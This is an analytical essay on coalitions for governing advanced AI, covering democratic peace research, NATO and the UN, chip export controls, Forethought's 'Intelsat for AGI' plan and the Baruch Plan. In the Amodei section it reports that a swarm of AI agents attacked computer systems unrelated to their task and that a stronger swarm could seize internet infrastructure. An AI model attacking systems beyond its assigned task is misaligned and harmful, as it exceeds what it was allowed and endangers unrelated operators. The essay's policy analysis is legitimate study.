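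Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, applied the same reasoning to pairs of states between 1950 and 1992. They found that a hidden factor would have to be 47 times more prevalent among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to overturn the association between democracy and peace. By this measure, that association is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

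This is strong evidence against a hidden common cause, but peace may still help produce democracy. Countries under threat tend to give more power to soldiers and presidents, so this effect probably explains some of the association. Doctors also know how smoke damages cells and can test it on animals, but nobody can experiment on states.

### Rosato, Gartzke and American power

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued in 2003 that the usual explanations for the democratic peace fail. If democracies respected each other's governments, the United States would not have worked to overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile during the Cold War. If accountability made leaders cautious, dictators would be cautious too, since a dictator who loses a war risks prison, exile or death, while a defeated prime minister usually just loses office. Rosato suggested that American power,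 rather than democracy, had kept the peace in Western Europe and the Americas since 1945.

Michael Doyle, who revived Kant's theory in the 1980s, replied that it needs representative government, respect for rights and trade to work together, so showing that each fails alone does not refute it. Defenders also point out that the American interventions were covert, perhaps because voters would not have supported open war against an elected government. This reply defends the claim about war, but the interventions still brought down governments. A coalition of peaceful states could contain a good deal of hidden coercion and still count as a success in data on wars.

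American power explains part of the pattern, but probably not most of it. In 1982 Argentina, then under military rule, and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands although both had defence treaties with the United States. *The Democratic Peace*, by Dafoe, Oneal and Russett, found that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies in the world grew after 1816, contrary to a claim that the effect had weakened. That trend began long before the United States dominated any region but its own, although the nineteenth century had few democracies to study.

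Erik Gartzke posed the most serious statistical challenge in 2007, with a theory called the capitalist peace. Modern wealth comes more from skills and investment than from land, so conquest is less profitable than it used to be. Countries with open financial markets can also show that they are serious without fighting, because a threat of war scares off investors and only a determined government will accept the loss. Once Gartzke accounted for economic development, open markets and similar foreign-policy interests, joint democracy no longer made a measurable difference.

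Imai and Lo tested whether factors like these could explain away the association in Gartzke's own data, decade by decade. In their appendix, only financial openness in the 1980s was strong enough to do so. With another definition of democracy, they also found no relationship between democracy and peace in the deadly disputes of the 1980s. These exceptions are too few to justify replacing the democratic peace entirely with a capitalist peace, though markets may still reduce conflict alongside democracy. The question matters for choosing a coalition's members because, if Gartzke is right, it could safely include a rich trading state such as Singapore, which is not a liberal democracy.

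The pattern is about as well established as anything in the study of war, but its cause is not. Someone who wants to create a coalition needs to know the cause to tell whether it would still operate among states competing for a decisive strategic advantage. None of the wars and disputes in the data involved a prize that large.

### Who would qualify

A democratic peace among members would not protect them from states outside the coalition. Democracies often fight non-democracies and sometimes start those wars, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 2003. If the main danger is war with an undemocratic rival, peace among members does little to reduce it directly.

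Membership would also be smaller than many people expect. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from the V-Dem Institute's network of experts to classify 179 countries at the end of 2025.

| Rule for joining | Countries that qualify | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections | 87 | 26% |
| Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that restrain the executive | 31 | 7% |

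The larger figure could be anywhere from 74 to 95, because some countries are close to the cutoff. India would not qualify under either rule.

The stricter rule is closer to Kant's argument, which depends on a ruler who cannot go to war alone. For the first time in more than fifty years, Nord and colleagues do not class the United States as a liberal democracy, so the rule would now exclude it. Their measure of how well Congress restrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century. A coalition therefore has to choose between applying the stricter rule and including the United States, the most powerful democracy.

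Members can also stop qualifying after they join. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, including seven members of the European Union, and only 18 that are becoming more democratic. The number of liberal democracies has fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31. In 2025, the total number of democracies fell only from 88 to 87, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*. Yearly changes are usually this small, but a technology can stay dangerous for much longer than a government stays in office.

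A coalition could expel a member that became a dictatorship, but it could not take back what that member had learned. If the coalition had shared a weapon or an advanced AI system, expulsion would create a well-armed rival. Waiting until a democracy looks secure before sharing anything would reduce this risk, though fifty years of liberal democracy did not guarantee lasting security in the United States.

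### Deudney's restraints

Kant's league would eventually abolish standing armies, but until then it would leave each state in sole charge of its own weapons. Daniel Deudney proposes that states restrain one another's weapons instead. He calls the idea behind this proposal republican security theory, because it extends the old republican principle of checks and balances to relations between states.

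In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy and hierarchy, and that technology has enlarged the area in which they have to avoid them. When the most destructive weapons could reach only the next valley, a city could be secure by organizing itself well. Nuclear missiles can reach anywhere, so the area is now the whole Earth. Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", which a review published by the Carnegie Council explains as an order that comes mainly from mutual restraints. He is willing to call the result a world government, but it would not hold all armed force.

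*The Philadelphian system* (1995) takes the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as a historical example and argues that it dealt with both war with other states and despotism at home. The federal government handled foreign affairs, but its regular army had only about 16,000 soldiers in 1860, and the states kept their own militias, so no president could easily have used the army to rule the states by force.

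The Union's failure in 1861 is a serious problem for the theory. The division of military power that protected the states from a tyrant also helped the Southern states fight for slavery. Slavery might have broken any union, but Deudney's arrangement has to keep the peace among today's rival great powers, which disagree about things almost as basic.

Jebari and Adler summarize Deudney's approach to nuclear weapons as demobilizing the weapons, separating them and slowing their use. A state could, for example, store its warheads far from its missiles and let foreign guards control the only road between them. It would still have a deterrent, but using it would take days instead of minutes, and everyone would see the preparations. Every state, even the strongest, would come to depend on these controls for its safety, and Deudney thinks this would give it a reason to keep them.

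The main difficulty is that cheating brings a greater advantage as everyone else disarms. Ten hidden missiles make little difference when two rivals each have a thousand ready to fire, but they could win a war if both sides have taken apart all their other missiles. The arrangement would need either very good inspections or a reserve on each side large enough to make a few hidden weapons useless. The arrangement also suits warheads better than software, which a state can copy and move without physical transport.

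### The League, the United Nations and NATO

States have founded three large organizations that resemble Kant's league in some ways. All three left the members' armies under national control.

| Organization | Who could join | Who could block action | Who enforced decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1920–46 | Any self-governing state that two-thirds of the Assembly accepted | Nearly any member of its Council, which needed unanimity | Members, by sanctions and possibly troops |
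| United Nations, since 1945 | Any "peace-loving" state that the Security Council and General Assembly accept | Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council | Members, when the Security Council authorizes it |
| NATO, since 1949 | European states that all existing members invite | Any member, because decisions need consensus | Members, each deciding what help to give |

The League could restrain small states when the great powers agreed. Greece invaded Bulgaria after a border shooting in October 1925, and it withdrew and paid compensation when the Council told it to. The League failed to restrain great powers. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and when the Assembly condemned it by 42 votes to 1 in February 1933, Japan left the League. Italy attacked Ethiopia, a fellow member, in October 1935. About fifty countries imposed sanctions, but they left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez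 Canal open to Italian ships. Italy had won by the following May.

This record is weak evidence against Kant, since the League admitted dictatorships and its design did not depend on its members' form of government. But it suggests that a promise to punish aggressors is not enough to keep the peace. Britain and France did not want to fight Italy over Ethiopia, partly because they hoped Italy would help them against Germany. The United States, which never joined the League, could keep selling oil to Italy.

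The founders of the United Nations tried to avoid the League's failures by giving the great powers a veto, so that the organization would never have to fight one of them. The Security Council authorized the defence of South Korea in 1950 while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, no permanent member objected strongly enough to use its veto, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed the resolution against the invasion. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but had no power to enforce its view. This severely limits the UN's ability to control a technology that the permanent members themselves are racing to build.

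NATO comes closest to a coalition of peaceful states, and it has the best record. Its members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, though each decides for itself how to respond. They have invoked the promise once, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, when neither was a member, but it has not invaded Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which joined in 2004. This suggests that the promise deters attacks, although Russia may also have wanted Ukraine more than it wanted the Baltic states.

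Peace inside NATO is harder to credit to democracy. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance, and Greece and Turkey both remained members under military rule. Greek and Turkish troops fought each other on Cyprus in 1974, but the two countries avoided a full war, partly because of American pressure. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. Nord and colleagues now class both Hungary and Turkey as autocracies that hold elections, and each can block any NATO decision.

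The North Atlantic Treaty also doesn't specify what the other members should do if the strongest member threatens one of them. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump refused to rule out using military force to take Greenland from Denmark. Denmark could not have relied on NATO for defense, because the alliance decides by consensus and the United States supplies much of its military strength.

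NATO's members have also never put their most dangerous weapons under joint control, although they trust each other enough to promise a common defence. The United States, Britain and France each keep the final decision over their own nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several member countries, which would have been a step towards Deudney's separate keys. France refused to take part, Britain was reluctant, and the United States dropped the plan within a few years.

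## A coalition of democracies that leads in AI

Several writers want democracies to cooperate more closely on AI than NATO's members ever have on nuclear weapons. The democracies would get ahead of their rivals together and then set terms for everyone else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called this an "entente" strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He wanted the coalition to discourage rivals with military superiority and to win over other countries by sharing the benefits of AI. Later proposals put more weight on safety. Combined, they amount to a plan with five steps:

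1. Democracies pool their chips, researchers and security.
2. They deny advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to their rivals.
3. They pull ahead in AI.
4. They spend part of the lead on safety, by slowing down at dangerous points while their rivals are still behind.
5. They offer other countries a share of the benefits for accepting the coalition's rules, until even the rivals would do better to accept than to compete.

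Without the fourth step, this is only a plan for winning a race. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the term "strategy of control" for policies that keep the most advanced AI within a small group of American allies. The Decoder saw the same thinking in an essay Amodei published in June 2026 and called it Cold War logic.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) turns the strategy into a proposed agreement between states. Each member would commit to regulating its own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems (especially with poorer countries), and helping to stop non-members from building dangerous ones. Sharing the benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and keeping chips from non-members would stop them from undercutting the countries that regulate.

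O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Instead, the body would write safety standards that members would put into their own laws. Its experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and powerful members such as the United States would use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI.

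The threat of expulsion works only if an expelled country loses the benefits of membership. A member that had received chips or a copy of an advanced model could leave and keep them, so O'Keefe wants forms of sharing that still work if a member defects. Paid access to a model run in another country would be safer in this respect than a copy, but it would leave poorer members dependent on richer ones.

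He also expects the agreement to work best if private companies develop AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that was building its own military AI would have to regulate itself. Restricting chips also blocks far more harmless uses than restricting highly enriched uranium, the material that nuclear inspectors track.

Unlike Amodei, O'Keefe leaves open whether members must be democracies. The United States and its allies would form the core because they control the chips, and most states willing to follow the rules could join.

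### Who controls the chips

No country can make the most advanced AI chips alone. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value.

| Part of the supply chain | Who controlled it in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Chips for training AI | Nvidia (United States) set the standard |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) made 90% of advanced AI chips |
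| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) was the only maker |
| Other equipment, wafers and intellectual property | Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain held key parts |
| Large cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta (United States) |

This leverage will shrink if China learns to make equally good chips. Export controls give China a strong reason to try, and O'Keefe thinks its success would seriously weaken his agreement unless China is admitted.

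American export controls also had a gap. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the United States already required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, issued a rule in November 2026 to close this gap.

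Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. TechCrunch estimates, according to The Vanguard USA, that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a very small part of a leading AI data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

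The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre in a third country needs American permission to start selling large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, as the National Law Review points out. But officials will decide on licences case by case, so the rule can be strict or lenient depending on who is in office.

The same rule abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule had nearly defined the membership of a coalition. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it divided the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. Even some NATO members objected to the ranking, and Turkel names Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania among its critics. The Diffusion Rule had also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned. Anyone who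 has a system's weights can run it without the enormous cost of training it, so restricting only chips would leave a large gap in a coalition's controls.

### Partners who are not all democracies

The closest existing thing to such a coalition is Pax Silica, a grouping that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power for AI. Its members have declared common aims but have no joint project to build AI. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Qatar is a monarchy, so Pax Silica's members are united by their usefulness to the supply chain rather than by their form of government.

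Member countries are still subject to American controls. The November rule added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the places that need a licence for advanced chips. Singapore was one of the first countries to sign the declaration. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based in Israel cannot get the "authorized" status open to those in closer allies, so some will face immediate disruption.

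O'Keefe expected allies to want formal procedures that would stop a powerful member from acting alone, and the rule illustrates why. The United States may have been right about the risk of smuggling, but it set the terms for its partners. The current arrangement is more an American policy with allied help than a coalition that makes decisions together.

### How much of the lead could be spent

The strategy's value depends on the size of the lead. Anthropic claimed in 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power. But *Compute Access Emerges As The Decisive Bottleneck In US-China Frontier AI Competition* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's paper, describes a narrow gap between the two sides' models. Chinese companies had made up for having fewer chips by exploiting loopholes and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Anthropic thought that stricter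 controls might widen the gap into a lasting American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so the controls it argues for would also help its business. Others think the gap is wider. In September 2026, Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger Western dominance.

That essay was about a change in Amodei's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

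Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen in order:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

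Amodei did not want a complete halt, and The Indian Express reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore also supported controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation and model theft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes his third step as coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls". By then he was also proposing laws to limit how fast AI could improve itself.

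Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The democracies' entire lead in Anthropic's hopeful scenario is only that long. If they slowed down alone for that time, they might lose all of it, so a slowdown of the length he wants probably requires China to slow down too.

A shorter delay could still help. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that the ability to pause for even a few months at a time would be hugely valuable while AI was improving fastest. But the coalition would have to know how far ahead it was, because if it underestimated its lead, it might not feel safe enough to pause. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a special division to track rivals' progress and prepare for emergencies such as the theft of a model.

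The members' own companies could also use up the lead by racing each other. O'Keefe's common safety standards would limit this, and a single joint project might prevent it if members agreed to stop training the most advanced models outside it.

### The first AGI project as a world government

A joint project might also end up governing people who never agreed to join it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone founding one.

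If the project solves the alignment problem, its AI will do what its designers intend, but someone must still decide whose instructions it follows when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AI and any later systems the AI helped to build. If AGI could quickly improve itself into a superintelligence, the board might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could stop it. The board could then automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent them from developing their own superintelligence.

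The project could choose to give this power away, for example by publishing its models. But for a time its board would decide what happened to the rest of the world.

Forethought takes this possibility seriously because nobody knows how fast, long-lasting or concentrated such a jump in AI's abilities would be. A slow improvement would give other countries time to catch up. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government is much stronger at the start and can take it over. Other countries could restrain a project run by one government by threatening war or withholding parts for chips. They would find it harder to restrain a coalition that had a larger combined army and the whole supply chain. Pooling power in this way also makes a coalition less likely to become one country's dictatorship.

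Forethought thinks that if the first project might become a world government, it becomes more desirable for governments to run it and for more than one to share control. Company boards were never designed to hold political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore them. If governments share control, the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. In a simple model in a footnote, each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to seize power and four would have to conspire, so the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2 percent.

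That number is too optimistic, because democracies do not go wrong independently. Many countries are becoming more autocratic at the same time, and one leader who seizes power can encourage or pressure others. Even so, needing the consent of several governments is clearly safer than needing only one.

Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that includes every country. It gives three reasons:

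- The United States would be unlikely to surrender so much power to the whole world. If others insisted on it, the Americans might go ahead alone.
- Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Most of the gain in moral diversity therefore comes from avoiding a dictator.
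- In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents thought that a strong leader or the military could govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 percent did.

The first reason is the strongest. Under the second, excluding billions of people counts as a small loss because of the scale used to measure the gain, which people in India or Nigeria would have little reason to accept. The survey is some evidence that wider membership would bring in more support for authoritarian rule. But what people tell a pollster does not determine how their government votes in an international body, and 31 percent is not reassuring either.

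The arrangement should also be temporary, since nobody knows how to design a good world government and people could think about it better with AGI's help. Votes should be weighted, because with one vote per country, about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. The weights should also be fixed, because if votes followed population, a country might gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. Forethought admits that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

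These are reasons to make a project more like this, but Forethought does not claim that such a project is best overall. It published the argument as work in progress.

### What Intelsat shows

Forethought's model for the project is Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), also by Forethought, tells its history. In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead to build the system alone, but it chose a joint project, partly to win influence over developing countries during the Cold War. It negotiated with a small group of allies, left out the United Nations and the Soviet Union, and reached a temporary agreement two years after Congress passed the necessary law. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969.

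Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join. Taiwan would not be a founder, even though it makes most advanced AI chips, because excluding it would make China more likely to take part.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat for AGI |
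|---|---|---|
| American share of the vote | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5% from other members, reduced to 8.5% after 60 days on some subjects | Two-thirds of the vote and two-thirds of the founders |
| Who does the technical work | Companies under contract | One or more AI companies under contract |
| When the terms change | New agreement in 1973, with the American vote capped at 40% | New agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |

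Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A non-member that also respected this limit would be "in good standing". It could buy access to the project's AI, and it would receive some of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would cut other countries off from all AI-related trade.

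Intelsat shows that a leading power will sometimes share control of an important technology with its allies, and that a small group can agree quickly. It gives much less reason to expect the leader to give up control later. In 1964 everyone expected Europe to catch up, so the Americans accepted less influence under the permanent agreement. With AGI, the American lead might grow instead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to make a similar concession.

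Intelsat's satellites also could not disarm another country. If its leading member had broken its promises, the other members would have lost a telephone service that they could eventually have replaced.

### Does exclusion make the race worse?

The physicist Max Tegmark called the entente strategy a delusion soon after Amodei proposed it. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so whichever side won the race would lose control of its AI. He wanted each country to set safety standards for its own companies and develop useful AI tools without racing to AGI.

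Forethought's plan would deliberately speed up development, at least at first. It would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get decisively ahead. Forethought accepts that AGI might arrive earlier as a result, and thinks being able to stop and start development is worth it.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how rivals respond. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If chip controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would stay at 0.4. Controls reduce the danger only if they increase the lead proportionally more than the enmity.

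The Chinese response to Amodei suggests that the increase in enmity could be large. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global AI governance. Global Times seldom strays far from the government's views, though its article was not an official reply. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objected that China was unlikely to negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger". The November chip rule also caused friction, and analysts told CNA that it would test the fragile détente between the two governments.

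Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

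History offers some support for combining exclusion with negotiation. During the Cold War, the Western allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, but this did not prevent agreements to limit nuclear weapons. Those agreements, however, were between two powers with large arsenals and little hope of getting permanently ahead. Amodei would be asking China to accept both limits and second place, a much less attractive offer.

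Tegmark's objection is decisive if the coalition's lead would be too short to solve the alignment problem, since winning the race would then be no better than losing it. The objection is weaker if a few months or years of careful work would be enough. Nobody knows whether the lead would be long enough, and a coalition would have to start racing before it found out.

### The strongest member

An American president might agree to share control while AGI was still being built and change his mind once it worked. To guard against this, Forethought's plan would put half the project's data centres outside the United States and give every founder a switch that could shut the system down. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. These arrangements resemble the separate keys that Deudney proposed for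 nuclear weapons. They depend on technology that may not be secure enough.

Dividing the weights might not stop whoever controls a working data centre from copying the model, because a model normally has to be unlocked to run. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, where the government could send in soldiers to seize them.

The voting rules also constrain the United States less than they appear to. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent of shares reserved for later members, but they could not vote. If they bought all of those shares and only the remaining ones counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two-thirds. The only remaining check on major decisions would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. Any four founders could therefore block a decision, but every founder other than the United States and New Zealand has a defence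 treaty with the United States, American troops on its territory, or both.

The United States would not need anyone's consent for everyday decisions. Forethought intends this because it thinks most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries influence over a few important choices. The United States seems unlikely to accept much less control.

The plan looks better when compared with the likely alternative, in which an American company or the American government builds AGI alone and allies have no formal influence. It looks worse if the project would concentrate power that several competing companies would otherwise share. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, which makes the checks more important but less certain to hold.

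### What outsiders would do

Countries left outside might act before seeing how the coalition behaved. Forethought expects the prospect of a world government to make them more likely to steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack data centres. It therefore wants the coalition to offer them benefits and promise to respect their sovereignty.

The promise has a serious commitment problem. A country that gives up its own AGI programme in return loses the means to punish the coalition for breaking its word, while the coalition gains those means just when it least needs that country's cooperation. Money paid in advance would be more believable than promises about the distant future, but it would not protect a nuclear power that feared being disarmed.

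The most convincing way to reassure outsiders would be to let them hold some of the shutdown switches or parts of the weights. But if China held enough of these to stop the project, it would no longer be an outsider, and the democratic coalition would have become an agreement between rivals. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. Refusing to share control with them avoids the dangers of sharing it, but creates a greater risk that they will attack.

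### A coalition of middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China are among those with the most to lose. Forethought suggests that other democracies should unite before they negotiate with Washington. Europeans bargained as a bloc in the Intelsat talks. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology and settled for the best deal they could get.

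They have more leverage now. The Netherlands could refuse to supply lithography machines, and other members could withhold equipment or close their markets to American AI. They could also forbid their citizens to work on American projects or build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that became Boeing's main competitor. Forethought also lists threats to supply China or to attack data centres, which it thinks might become plausible if governments came to believe that someone else's AGI would leave them powerless.

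A milder version could be useful much sooner. Middle powers could agree on common safety standards and make compliance a condition of access to their markets. They could also insist that an American project include joint inspections, and refuse to join one that gave them only a share of the profits.

Their leverage is strongest early, because withholding new machines doesn't affect the chips that American companies already have. Once those companies had enough chips to build AGI, a supply threat would come too late. The United States can also put pressure on its partners, since it provides much of their defence and its export rules cover foreign products made with American technology. It would prefer that they never built a serious alternative. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security, an American research institute, recommended giving partners access to useful AI applications,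 partly to reduce their demand for their own advanced computing power (CNAS, 2025).

A coalition that included neither leading power could not stop the two from racing. It might persuade the United States to share control, but only if its members acted together before they were sure that AGI was close. They would have to do this even though cheap access to American AI would give each of them a reason to make a separate deal.

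## What past agreements on dangerous technology achieved

A coalition that excludes its main rival can slow that rival down, but getting the rival to accept limits requires an agreement that includes it. Rival states have signed many such agreements over the past century, with very mixed results. The most ambitious proposal, a 1946 plan to end national control of atomic energy, never came into force.

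### The plan to own the atom

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the plan for lessons about later technologies such as AI. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the American government needed a proposal to bring to it. The government turned to a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. They relied on consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the group finished its report in March 1946.

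The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspections alone would fail. Much of the work of making a bomb is also needed to fuel a power station, so an inspector could watch a national plant every day without knowing what its owners would do with the material next year. The report therefore proposed giving the dangerous parts of the industry to a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed that the authority own or lease uranium and thorium wherever they occurred in useful quantities, and keep searching for new deposits. It would also run the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs, and do its own research, including research on weapons. Countries and companies could still build power stations under licence, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi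 and Dafoe point out that this is not technically possible, though physicists then believed it was. The report did not rely on denaturing alone, and it warned that the boundary between safe and dangerous work might change, so the authority would have to keep revising it.

Ownership by the authority would have made cheating much easier to recognize. Because only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would have been a violation, whatever its owner intended. If countries had been allowed to mine uranium under inspection, an inspector who found a mine would have had to work out what it was for.

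The consultants also planned for the treaty's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would get far ahead if each seized the plants on its own soil. However, this safeguard would have given every great power a start on a bomb.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the order of steps

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and gave him the power to change it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work, and on 14 June 1946 he offered the UN commission a tougher version. Private companies would do much of the mining and refining. A country that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

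The Acheson-Lilienthal report left out punishment. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, the omission was meant to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

The veto became the main point of dispute, although several American critics thought it hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war with or without a vote. This seems right, since the League of Nations had no trouble condemning Italy in 1935, but its members did not want to fight. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto for treaty violations was essential, so he had little room to compromise.

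Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty. It began where the American plan ended.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making, owning or using atomic weapons |
| Next step | The authority takes control of dangerous plants in stages | Countries destroy all existing bombs within three months |
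| Last step | The United States gives up its bombs | Countries consider how to check compliance |
| Punishment | By the United Nations, without a veto | By each country under its own laws |

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States could have gone on making bombs through most of the process. It would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile only once the international authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment 2005). Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted from the early stages and then stopped.

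The Soviet sequence had the opposite flaw, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs, their only advantage over the larger Soviet army, before anyone had agreed on how to look for secret ones. Splitting the process into stages did not solve the commitment problem both governments faced, since whoever gave something up early had to trust the other side to continue.

Oppenheimer's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* had tried to reduce the problem by tying the transfer of American knowledge to the authority's needs. If the authority was about to design a reactor, for example, the United States would have to supply what the designers needed in time. This would have required the Americans to share information on a schedule they did not fully control, but it did not address the bombs.

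### Why historians think it failed

On 31 December 1946 the commission approved the Baruch Plan by 10 votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Discussions continued for a while, but by then both sides were using them mainly for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN authority. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation wrote in 1946 that the authority would "in reality" probably be American.

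Many American officials saw the bomb as the only defence of Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. They were also too confident about their lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. The two countries' stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

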